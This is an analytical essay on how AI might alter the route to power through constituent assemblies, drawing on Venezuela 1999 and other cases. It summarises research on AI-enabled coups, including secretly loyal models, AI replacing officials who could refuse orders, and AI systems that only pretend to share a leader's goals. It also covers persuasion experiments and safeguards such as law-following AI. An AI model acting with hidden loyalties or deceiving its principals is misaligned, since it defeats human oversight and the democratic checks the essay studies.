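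Brewer-Carías's contrast between Honduran and Venezuelan judges is a little unfair to the Venezuelans. The Honduran constitution reserved referendums to Congress, so the judge in Tegucigalpa could stop Zelaya without ruling on the people's sovereignty. Venezuela's electoral statute let a president call a referendum, and when the judges interpreted it in January 1999, the president had not yet issued a decree they could suspend. Ecuadorian judges ruled in 2025 that a consultation was only the start of a procedure with fixed limits. The Venezuelans could have ruled the same way, but they would have had to infer those limits because they had no article like the one the Ecuadorians applied.

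Venezuela also had a lawful way to remove a president. In 1993 the Supreme Court found grounds to try Carlos Andrés Pérez, and the Senate suspended him from office. Chávez gave his opponents much less reason to use this procedure than Castillo gave Peru's Congress. Chávez changed his decree when the court objected, and voters had already elected the assembly by the time it moved against Venezuela's Congress.

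The convening referendum is the most awkward comparison, because the same barrier stopped Noboa and helped Chávez. Both men had recently won about 56 percent in a presidential election. Chávez held his referendum less than five months later, and Noboa held his after seven. Turnout differed even more, because Ecuador requires most adults to vote. About four in five registered voters took part there in 2025, compared with only 38 percent in Venezuela. At 80 percent turnout, Chávez would have needed about 4.4 million yes votes to win, and he received 3.63 million, though many of the Venezuelans who stayed at home may also have supported him.

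## What AI could change at each step of the process

Chávez took 316 days to get from his first decree to a ratified constitution. The assembly did not exist for the first 173 of those days, because voters had to decide whether to convene it and then elect its members. An AI-enabled actor might get through the same steps faster, or win at steps where Zelaya, Castillo and Noboa lost. An AI-enabled actor is a person or small group whose political, legal or coercive capacity comes largely from control of advanced AI, such as a president with privileged access to a powerful model or the head of the company that makes it.

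Very little published work covers AI and constituent assemblies together. Researchers have studied AI's relation to coups, persuasion, and legal reasoning separately, so claims about how AI might change a repeat of Venezuela's 1999 constituent assembly are mostly inferences from that work.

### Three risk factors for a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could help a few people take over a state. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

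1. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Even dictators currently depend on people who can refuse an order.
2. The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve an army or a ministry but secretly serve him. If these systems help to build their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on.
3. A few executives or officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and automation may reduce the number of people inside each one who have full access.

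Exclusive access to AI matters most for a legal route to power. Forethought claims that it would strengthen both ordinary coups and the gradual removal of checks on a leader, by helping with political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. In one of the invented scenarios in its report, a head of state uses AI to win landslides, takes opponents to court selectively and invokes emergency powers. He then dissolves the legislature and installs his own governing body. Venezuela's 1999 assembly treated Congress similarly, but it could cite two popular votes, whereas the leader in the scenario holds no such vote.

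These arguments concern future systems, and the authors say it is unclear how much better than humans AI will be at campaigning and political strategy. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a May 2026 forum post by a user called callumzc, asks whether Claude Mythos has brought the danger closer. The AI company Anthropic considered this model too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The post argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption at a decisive moment. It also argues that Anthropic became the judge of who could defend themselves by giving selected companies early access so they could repair their own systems.

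The first argument is about hacking, and a president who hacked the electoral register would be breaking the law. The second also applies to legal and political uses, because the owner of the best system still decides who gets it first.

### Winning a mandate

AI could help a candidate without a party organization argue individually with millions of voters. It would not necessarily give that candidate the same opportunity Chávez had. He won the presidency after Venezuela's two main parties collapsed, and no campaign technique caused that collapse.

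*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had chosen the issues.

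The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
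| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. (Their row uses a separate estimate for the second experiment. Calculated the same way, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

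In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

None of the four experiments measured a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a long conversation, and they say results may differ for higher-stakes choices such as picking a candidate. They cite earlier experiments by other researchers in which AI shifted voters' preferences, and their own work in which it got people to sign petitions. A petition can start the process of calling an assembly if it is signed by 12 percent of voters in Ecuador, or 15 percent in Venezuela. An AI-enabled actor who held no office could use that route, though an electoral authority would still have to accept the signatures.

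### Getting past the court

Forethought's claim about legal weaknesses seems to fit 1999 only partly. Chávez relied on a gap in an electoral statute, but lawyers had already asked the Supreme Court about that gap before he was elected, and he still needed judges who would accept his argument.

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tests whether AI can find legal flaws that lawyers have missed. The term "zero-day" comes from computer security, where it means a vulnerability that the defenders don't yet know about. The paper's main example is Australia's rule, in force since 1901, that dual citizens cannot sit in parliament. In 2017, several members learned that they were dual citizens. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government was in danger of losing its majority.

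In one test, lawyers planted serious flaws in real legislation, and six AI models had to find them by comparing the original with the altered text. The best model succeeded 10 percent of the time, with a margin of error larger than the score. The others scored between 2 and 7 percent. All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

We could not learn much about constituent assemblies from a high score anyway. Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a flaw that takes effect immediately, without litigation or anyone's discretion. But Chávez's reading of the statute had no effect until judges accepted it and voters voted on his referendum question.

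AI might also influence the judges. Coan and Surden (2025), writing about American constitutional law, report that leading models produce coherent and persuasive analysis of almost any constitutional question. They warn that its apparent objectivity may deceive judges. In their abstract for *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), they add that the models' answers are highly sensitive to the wording of the question and to counterarguments.

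The Venezuelan case of January 1999 shows why wording matters. A judge could ask a model whether a president may consult the people on a matter of national importance, or whether he may have an assembly elected that the constitution does not mention. Under the 1961 constitution, the model would probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Judges can also let the wording decide the answer without using a model, and arguably did in this case. AI adds the danger that many judges might rely on the same model, whose owner has an interest in the case. This is speculation, since Coan and Surden describe how models respond, not how they have affected any court's ruling.

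Faster legal work probably wouldn't have saved much time. Opponents of the 1999 decree waited six weeks for a ruling against its second question, mainly because a judge rejected their first lawsuits. In Ecuador in 2025, the Constitutional Court ruled on Noboa's second decree within a day, and his lawyers took about as long to correct it. AI could let either side file many more cases, which might help exhaust a small court or a poorly funded opposition.

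### Electing the assembly

The 1999 electoral rule gave Chávez's supporters nearly every seat, partly because they divided their national candidates between two lists. An AI system could find a tactic like this, but anyone could also work it out by hand. Maduro didn't need sophisticated help in 2017 either to see who would benefit from giving small municipalities extra weight. In both elections, the leader gained most of his advantage from his power to write the rules.

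AI could be more useful for getting supporters to follow such a plan, because each voter needs the right list of names and a reason to stick to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. They also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. They didn't study those operations, and the reports don't establish that the operations changed any election result.

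The opposition in 1999 might have benefited more from AI, since its voters never agreed on a common list for the national seats. Any adviser could have pointed out this problem, but the other candidates would still have had to withdraw.

### Drafting the constitution

Albert and Frazier, two legal scholars at the University of Texas, open their draft article *Should AI Write Your Constitution?* with the claim that AI can now write one for any country. They don't want AI to do the whole job, but they argue that it could sensibly help with some steps, since some need much less public participation than others. They write as advisers who want better constitutions, and their article is the nearest thing in the literature to a study of AI in a constituent assembly.

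If writing the text slows the process down, AI's ability to draft it would matter a great deal to someone in a hurry. Kazakhstan replaced its constitution in 2026 using an official commission instead of an elected assembly, and its timetable suggests that writing can be very quick. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev formed the commission on 21 January. It had 130 members, according to the news agency Trend. A draft appeared on 31 January, according to the government's *Regarding the New Draft Constitution of the Republic of Kazakhstan*. The commission had a final text by 11 February, after twelve sessions. Tokayev called a referendum that day, and voters overwhelmingly approved the constitution on 15 March.

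But the commission had earlier work to build on. *President of Kazakhstan to sign decree on nationwide referendum for new constitution* (Usmanova, 2026) traces the reform to a September 2025 speech in which Tokayev proposed a single-chamber parliament. A working group began in October, and the commission used its material. Citizens and organizations had also sent in more than 2,000 proposals, according to DKNews' *Kazakhstan's Constitution Is Being Revised Publicly*. A week after the commission was formed, its members received a consolidated set of amendments affecting 84 percent of the old text (Usmanova, 2026, *Kazakhstan moves to revamp majority of its constitution with key amendments*). Officials must have written much of this beforehand. Counting from October, the drafting took about four months.

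AI does not seem to explain the speed of the reform. Usmanova mentions AI only as part of the modern economy the reform was supposed to serve. Somebody may have used it to sort the public's proposals, which current systems can do, but the reports credit lawyers, officials and the public.

A more likely explanation is that nobody who could have blocked the text wanted to. Elvira Azimova chaired both the commission and the Constitutional Court. Many members of parliament served on the commission, and Tokayev later thanked them for passing nine packages of legislation to match the new constitution, in a speech published by his office, Akorda. They passed these packages even though the old parliament was to lose its powers on 1 July, when the new constitution was due to take effect, as Trend reported.

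OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, notes that under Kazakhstan's new constitution the president can now appoint the heads of the Supreme Court and the Central Election Commission, and sees this as part of a broader consolidation of power. *Kazakhstan has a new constitution. What's next?* (Mazorenko, 2026) cites analysts who think the constitution strengthens the existing system. Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) predicts an authoritarian system that depends more on institutions and less on one man.

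When drafters had to bargain, writing took little of the time. Bolivia's assembly spent months on its voting rule, and Congress later reopened the text to satisfy the eastern departments. AI can produce a compromise clause in seconds, but a landowner or a regional governor still has to accept it.

By a rough calculation, faster drafting could have shortened Venezuela's process by at most 111 days. If the assembly had had a finished constitution on the day it was elected, and voters had ratified it 32 days later (the time between Tokayev's decree and the Kazakh referendum), the whole process would have taken 205 days instead of 316.

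Chávez may not have wanted a quick draft. His assembly governed while it drafted, and Maduro's governed without ever producing a constitution. For a leader who wants an assembly mainly for its power over other institutions, a quick draft is a disadvantage because it removes the reason for keeping the assembly in session.

### Replacing officials

An assembly can order a judge dismissed or a congress closed, but other people have to carry out the order. Ecuador's police did so in 2007, while Peru's army and police refused to support Castillo in 2022. Replacing officials also takes people willing to serve, and most of the judges chosen by lot for Ecuador's new Supreme Court refused.

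AI could change this step the most, if Forethought is right about loyal systems. Government employees can delay, leak or refuse an order, and a head of state who replaced them with loyal AI would remove that check. Forethought is especially worried about institutions designed to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. Bolivia's Electoral Court twice stopped Morales from holding a referendum on his own terms, whereas an AI system loyal to him would have let it go ahead.

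In most countries, the law would still require a human judge or commissioner to sign decisions, so a leader could not appoint an AI in their place. But a handful of loyal appointees with AI staff could perhaps do the work of a ministry whose officials had resigned, which would make mass refusal less effective. Forethought also points out that governments seldom use all their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could investigate every opponent for minor offences and still say it was only enforcing the law.

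The evidence for this is weak. Forethought offers reasoning and invented scenarios, and both depend on AI systems more capable and more widely deployed than those of 2025. No government has yet replaced an electoral commission or a supreme court's staff with AI.

A smaller change could come sooner, because a police officer given an order today might ask an AI assistant whether it is lawful. When the assembly told the police officer in Tavoria to lock the doors of congress, the officer had only the rules in force and the court's rulings to go by. If thousands of officials asked the same system about the same order on one morning, its answer could matter as much as a court judgment. Forethought describes a military version in which conspirators hack an advisory system to tell every officer that the coup has already succeeded.

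When a constituent assembly claims original power, authorities may disagree about what the law is, and even an honest AI system would struggle to decide which to follow. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, but admits that it is unclear what a system should do in such a constitutional crisis. Deferring to the highest court would not always help. Forethought reasons that soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed legislative power. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal made such a claim in March 2017 and partly backed down within days, but the armed forces stayed with the government.

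A model's answer would also depend on rules written by the company that built it. Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* examines it as a founding text. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, argues that such documents are too important to leave to the companies.

### Ratifying the text

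Voters approved the new constitutions in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia by comfortable margins, so AI persuasion would not have changed the results. It could matter more where a government expects to lose, as in Chile's two referendums on ratifying a new constitution or Ecuador's 2025 vote on convening an assembly.

In Ecuador 61.58 percent voted no. About 19 percent of the no voters would have had to change sides to reverse the result. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. If that rate applied to a referendum, roughly two in five no voters would have needed a long conversation with the government's AI shortly before voting. The share needed would be higher in practice, because some of the 48 percent would probably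 have changed their answers anyway, and higher still if opponents had an AI system of their own.

Timing matters because the effect fades. The researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Chávez took about ten months to get from his first decree to his ratifying referendum. A leader who won people over at the start of such a process would have to win them over again before the referendum. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

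People who knew less about an issue were somewhat easier for AI to persuade. Its lead over humans was 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed. Most voters know little about a constitution, since few will read all 411 articles of a text like Bolivia's, and many may now ask a chatbot to explain it. They would have trouble spotting a dishonest explanation. In the experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

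Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to their models, because a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. In a referendum to ratify a constitution, a company that wanted a yes vote could have its chatbot argue well for the new constitution and weakly against it. The opposition might never notice, since each voter sees only their own conversation.

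## Who could use the route lawfully, and what would stop them

An AI system can generate arguments for a new constitution, but a person or institution with legal power has to call the assembly, and voters have to elect it. Whether an AI-enabled actor could use this route lawfully depends mostly on the office it holds, but also on whether "lawful" means permitted by the rules in force, approved by a court, or accepted afterwards.

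### An elected head of government

A president starts with more legal power than anyone else. In Venezuela, Article 348 lets the president initiate an assembly, and ruling 378 allows this without first holding a referendum, so the only vote the president needs is the election of the assembly's members. In Ecuador, the president also needs the Constitutional Court's review and a majority in a convening referendum. In Colombia, Congress has to pass a law before anybody votes.

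Calling an assembly can therefore be lawful, but using it to close a legislature is harder to justify. Neither Venezuela's 1961 constitution nor Ecuador's 1998 constitution allowed this, although Venezuela's current one comes close by forbidding existing authorities to obstruct an assembly. A president who closes the legislature this way needs judges to approve it, or officials and citizens to tolerate it. AI could help the president most with officials, by making their refusal to cooperate matter less.

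Forethought imagines a popular president who installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign, and judges under pressure let the automation go ahead. If he later called an assembly, the court ruling that helped him most might be one made several years earlier by judges who thought they were deciding a dispute about staffing. Forethought also points out that leaders have ordinary reasons to want loyal systems before they think of seizing power, so a court might not find a bad motive.

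### A candidate or party

A candidate can campaign on a promise to call an assembly, as Chávez did in 1998. In Venezuela or Ecuador, a party that does not hold the presidency could also start the process by petition. AI that can hold millions of conversations at once might make it much easier to collect the signatures.

Petitioners would gain more in Ecuador than in Venezuela. An Ecuadorian request for an assembly must include the rules for electing it, so a party could propose its own seat formula, subject to the court's review and the referendum. Venezuela's constitution does not specify who writes those rules, so even if a party there collected the required signatures, a hostile president or legislature could design the election.

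A candidate or party could succeed in all three senses of "lawful", and voters would have several chances to refuse. The objection to a candidate with privileged access to AI is mostly about fairness, since using a better model than one's opponents breaks no obvious rule. Campaign finance law might apply, though. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reports that in November the state's voters approved limits on contributions from certain regulated utilities and government contractors, and wider disclosure of online political advertising. An AI company that sells to the state might fall under similar limits, but it is less clear that lending a candidate a model nobody else has would count as a contribution.

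### An AI company without public office

A company cannot issue a decree, introduce a bill or stand for election, so an officeholder has to act for it at each step. But it can pay for a signature drive, lend its best model to a campaign and sell software to the resulting government, and much of this is legal. Forethought concedes that some misuse related to coups is hard to distinguish from lawful activity such as lobbying, and that some steps that would help a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal.

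A company could therefore stay within the rules while an ally took every step that a court might review. The company would not need a judge's consent, because it would not be claiming any public power. Its weak point is public acceptance. Under Schmitt's standard, citizens who silently resign themselves to a president they dislike have consented, but they can hardly consent to an arrangement they don't know about. If they learned of it after ratification, they would have reason to withdraw any acceptance they had given.

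### An AI system acting for itself

None of these constitutions lets an AI system vote, sign a petition or sit in an assembly, so a system pursuing its own aims would have to persuade, pay or deceive people who can. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. He might win at first and then lose power to those systems.

It is unclear whether such a system would be breaking the law. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, even when it regulates a corporation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many offences depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine. A prosecutor would have to find a responsible person, and there might not be one.

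An AI system could lawfully hold public power only if people changed a constitution to allow it. Human voters or legislators would then have made the decision, and the dispute would be about how they were persuaded.

### Article V: 34 states, 38 states and no national vote

Many leading AI companies operate from the United States, where the federal constitution gives none of these actors a direct way to call an assembly. Under Article V, Congress "shall call" a convention if the legislatures of 34 of the 50 states apply for one. The convention can propose amendments, but they take effect only if 38 states ratify them, through either their legislatures or state conventions, whichever Congress chooses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* notes that the president cannot veto these amendments. No such convention has ever been held,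 and all 27 existing amendments were proposed by Congress.

Americans do not vote in a national referendum at any stage, so a president who had just won 56 percent of the vote could not use Chávez's method. But the lack of a referendum also reduces the number of people an AI-enabled actor would have to persuade. In March 2026 an Idaho Senate committee rejected an application for a convention on a balanced federal budget by five votes to four, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho Senate committee rejects call to amend U.S. Constitution through convention* (2026). One senator could have reversed that decision. The state's lower house had passed the application by 36 to 34. The persuasion experiments described earlier used strangers chatting about policies they had little stake in, so they are weak evidence on whether AI could persuade a legislator who has a party, a voting record and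 colleagues to consider.

Applying for a convention has been slow. The balanced-budget campaign of the 1970s and early 1980s took seven years of organized work to win over 32 legislatures. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2016 that the internet and social media had greatly shortened the time it takes to build such a movement. AI might shorten it again. Ratification would still be difficult, because 13 states can block an amendment, and in most states either chamber of the legislature can stop the state from ratifying.

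### The count in 2026

The Convention of States campaign wants a convention limited to federal spending, federal power and term limits for federal officials. Early in 2026, Kansas became the twentieth state to apply, leaving the campaign 14 short of the 34 needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here’s what happens at 34*. The Kansas constitution had required a supermajority of legislators for an application since 1974, but a federal judge ruled in November 2025 that a state constitution could not impose that requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Tosses Kansas Law on US Constitutional Conventions* (2025).

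The balanced-budget campaign is further along, since Idaho would have been its twenty-ninth state. Doug Ricks, a Republican senator who co-sponsored the Idaho resolution, said the intention was to frighten Congress into acting, without holding a convention. This may have worked once, in 1912, when the Senate agreed to propose the direct election of senators after 25 of the 48 states had applied for a convention.

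Some supporters claim that Congress already has enough applications. Walker (2026) and the economist Steve Hanke say in *It is time for a state to take Congress to court* that 39 states had active applications in 1979, 30 for a convention on fiscal responsibility and nine for one on any subject. They argue that Congress has owed the states a convention ever since, and that a state attorney general should sue to get it. The State Legislators Article V Caucus reports the same total in *Congress Has Failed Us*, citing the National Federalism Commission, an interstate body that is itself preparing for a convention.

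The claim fails if applications for a convention open to any subject do not count towards a convention on one subject, because only 30 of the required 34 would remain. *Counting to Two Thirds*, a paper from the Federalist Society, called this question "almost unexamined". The uncertainty resembles the gap that Chávez found in Venezuela's electoral law, since a court that accepted Walker's reading could require Congress to call a convention without any new state applications. Some lawyers expect judges to refuse the case as a "political question", one the constitution leaves to the elected branches. Congress would then decide whether the threshold had been met, even though a convention is meant to bypass Congress.

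### Could a convention exceed its mandate?

Opponents, including Common Cause on the left and the John Birch Society on the right, fear a "runaway" convention, called to discuss the budget, that then rewrites everything else. Dorothy Moon, who chairs Idaho's Republican Party, supports a balanced budget but praised the Idaho committee for rejecting the application, warning in a press release that the risks "could extend far beyond a single amendment". The Congressional Research Service lists the possibility of a runaway convention among several questions that Article V leaves open, including whether Congress could refuse to send the states an amendment outside the convention's subject.

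Walker answers that a majority of the states at the convention would set its scope, and that most states with active applications want to discuss only fiscal responsibility. This is a weak guarantee, because a majority could also widen the scope. Ricks makes the much better argument that 38 states would have to ratify any amendment. They would do so outside the convention, where its delegates could not outvote them.

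The precedent of 1787 makes even this less certain. Gem State Chronicle's *The Article V Bluff?* counts it among the strongest arguments against a convention. Congress had endorsed a meeting in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Any change to the Articles required the agreement of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states approved it. Rhode Island sent no delegates. The new federal government began work in 1789 with eleven states.

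Changing the ratification rule was unlawful under the rules in force. No national court had the power to approve the change, so the constitution became lawful by acceptance. Defenders of the convention reply that several states had given their delegates broad instructions, and that Congress forwarded the draft to the states. These replies address the complaint about the delegates' mandate, but not why ratification by nine states was enough when the existing rules required the consent of all thirteen.

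The Philadelphia convention also differed from the Venezuelan assembly in disbanding once it had finished its text, after four months, and in dismissing no one. The existing Congress kept sitting until the new one replaced it, and no state came under the new constitution before ratifying it. The convention is a precedent for delegates proposing more than they were asked to and lowering the threshold for approval, but not for delegates governing. A convention today that declared 30 ratifications sufficient would need federal officials, judges and soldiers to treat the result as law, and all of them have sworn to support the current constitution, which requires 38.

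### State constitutions

State conventions are easier to call. In 14 states, the question of holding one is supposed to go on the ballot automatically after a fixed number of years, according to The Downballot's *Voters in two states could soon choose to rewrite their constitutions*. Michigan asked its voters on 3 November 2026. A yes vote would have led to the election of 148 delegates, and the 1963 constitution would have stayed in force if voters had later rejected the delegates' text, according to CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means*. Yes had led by 47 to 31 in an earlier poll, but the Associated Press called the result for no on election night. About three-quarters of the ballots in an early count were against.

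Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote at least once every twenty years on whether to hold a constitutional convention, but the legislature has not put the question to voters since 1970. In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for April 2027. The current attorney general and a former one say he exceeded his authority (Hoberock 2026, *Current, former attorneys general say Stitt constitutional convention measure is illegal*). A former legislator has sued, and the state's highest court must decide whether the vote can go ahead.

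Tulsa Today's *Who Rewrites OK'S Constitution?* (2026) argues that Governor Stitt may set the date of an election on a lawful question but perhaps may not create the question himself. Venezuelan judges faced a similar distinction in January 1999. Stitt has a better case than Chávez had, because Oklahoma's constitution requires someone to put the question to voters. But he could achieve much less, since the federal constitution and federal courts would still bind whatever Oklahoma adopted.

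### Refusals, audits and shared access

The barriers described so far are legal. Forethought proposes others that developers would build into AI or into the way they supply it.

It recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups and write that rule into model specs, the documents that define how a model should behave. Separate groups would try to get the models to break the rule, and reviewers would search usage logs for patterns not visible in any single conversation. Contracts with governments would contain similar restrictions, which a president could not change alone.

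This kind of rule is hard to apply to constituent assemblies because almost all of the work is ordinary legal and political work, such as drafting a referendum question or calculating how a seat formula would affect each party. A model that refused to do this for Chávez would presumably also refuse the Colombian students of 1990 or Chile's Congress in 2019. A model could refuse more selectively, for example by declining to draft an order that closes a legislature, but by then the leader may have other help. An assembly could also declare the limits in a software contract void if it claimed the same powers as Ecuador's assembly, which cancelled most mining concessions with one mandate. The supplier could still cut off a service it ran itself, if its managers were willing.

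To find secret loyalties, auditors would examine a model's inner workings, training data and training code. Developers would divide the work between teams and take a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later tampering would show. Forethought admits that detection needs more research and that a company may refuse outsiders full access. Even a perfect audit would not flag a ministry's AI that a president had openly ordered to put his instructions first, because that loyalty is not secret.

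Forethought also wants developers to share their best systems, so that no small group has a monopoly. It wants skill in political strategy shared widely, at least with auditors, every political party and foreign governments. It would restrict military capabilities much more tightly, because more users means more people who might misuse them. Sharing would help an opposition that needs legal advice or a better campaign. It would have done less for Venezuela's opposition in 1999, which was losing partly because Chávez had written the electoral rules, and better advice would not have given it the power to write them.

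These proposals come from reasoning about future systems, and Forethought reports no test of any of them against a leader trying to get round them. It accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them, but hopes they would still deter people who would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

### AI trained to follow the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article develops one safeguard much further. It concerns AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. A "law-following" agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. The alternative, an "AI henchman", obeys the law only when breaking it would harm that person too much. The article compares the henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search of his car.

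One proposal is for the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Constitutional law and the core of criminal law would matter most. Agents would not have to obey every law perfectly, and could sometimes take a legal risk. Proponents think the case is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from being sued afterwards. Anyone wanting to use an agent there might first have to show that it follows the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent assessment, traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders is still responsible.

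Law-following AI agents would preserve a check on the use of constituent assemblies that automation might otherwise remove. Ecuador's police could have refused to keep 57 legislators out of Congress, but an AI agent that controlled the entry passes and obeyed every order would not have refused.

*Legal Alignment* raises the objection to law-following AI that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, and that actions which are harmless when one person does them may be damaging when billions of agents do them very quickly. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post, argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law. Supporters of the idea are also cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call it a "plausibly desirable" form of the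 technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

The main difficulty here, as described earlier, is that authorities may disagree about what the law is once an assembly claims original power. An agent instructed to follow the law would still have to work out whose account of it to accept.

### One administrator, three instructions: Caracas, 1999

The following example is inference, in which the events are real but the AI system is invented. Suppose the system runs the Venezuelan state's payroll, controls entry passes to public buildings and prepares elections. Its designers have told it which authority to obey when orders conflict, which could be the constitution's text, the highest court or the government.

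| | The constitution's text | The highest court | The government |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Prepares a consultation, but not the election of an assembly | Prepares a consultation and has no clear answer about the election | Takes no orders from Chávez, who is not yet president |
| August | Refuses to remove judges | Refuses at first, then probably complies | Complies |
| December | Refuses to remove Congress and the Supreme Court | Cannot tell which court is the highest | Complies |

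On 20 January, the day after the Supreme Court's two rulings, Chávez's advisers ask the system to prepare a referendum and the election of an assembly. The 1961 constitution does not forbid a consultation, but it does not mention an assembly. The court has approved the consultation and left the question of an assembly open, so a system that obeys the court has to choose whether to follow only its narrow ruling or also its much broader reasoning. A system that obeys the government takes orders from Rafael Caldera until Chávez becomes president on 2 February. From then on it would publish whatever Chávez signed, including the referendum question that the court struck down in March.

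The instructions clearly give different results in August. On 19 August the assembly declared an emergency in the courts and set up a commission that could suspend and dismiss judges. Suppose the commission orders the system to stop a judge's salary and cancel her pass. The constitution gave an assembly no such power, so its text requires the system to refuse. So do the court's rulings from March and April, which held that the existing constitution bound the assembly. But on 23 August a majority of the Supreme Court adopted a statement accepting the emergency measures, and Chief Justice Sosa resigned the next day. The statement was not a judgment in a case, so the system would have to decide whether to treat it as a ruling. A human clerk would have had the same difficulty, but the system would apply one answer to every judge in the country within seconds.

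By December it is unclear even who the authorities are. Voters approved the new constitution on the 15th. A week later, before it took effect, the assembly issued a decree that the voters had not seen, dissolving Congress, dismissing the Supreme Court and naming a new tribunal. The 1961 constitution did not allow this. The new one gave the choice of judges to an elected legislature, with civil society groups taking part in the nominations, so a system applying the text of either constitution would have to refuse. A system that obeys the highest court cannot tell which court that is, because the answer depends on the disputed decree. The new tribunal, which the decree had created, upheld it early in 2000.

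Obeying the constitution's text would have protected Congress and the judges best. But under the same rule, the system would have refused to run Colombia's election of December 1990, which the old Colombian constitution did not allow either, and so would have blocked an assembly that rival parties had agreed on. And if the system in Caracas had kept to the 1961 constitution through the following year, it would have continued to pay a Congress that no longer met.

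A designer might instead tell the system to stop whenever the authorities disagree, and to delay any order that would be hard to reverse. The designer could also have it alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, as Forethought suggests AI should do. But in August 1999 the obvious parties to alert were Congress and the Supreme Court, and the assembly claimed authority over both. A pause would also have left the judges on the payroll, which was what the assembly's opponents wanted.
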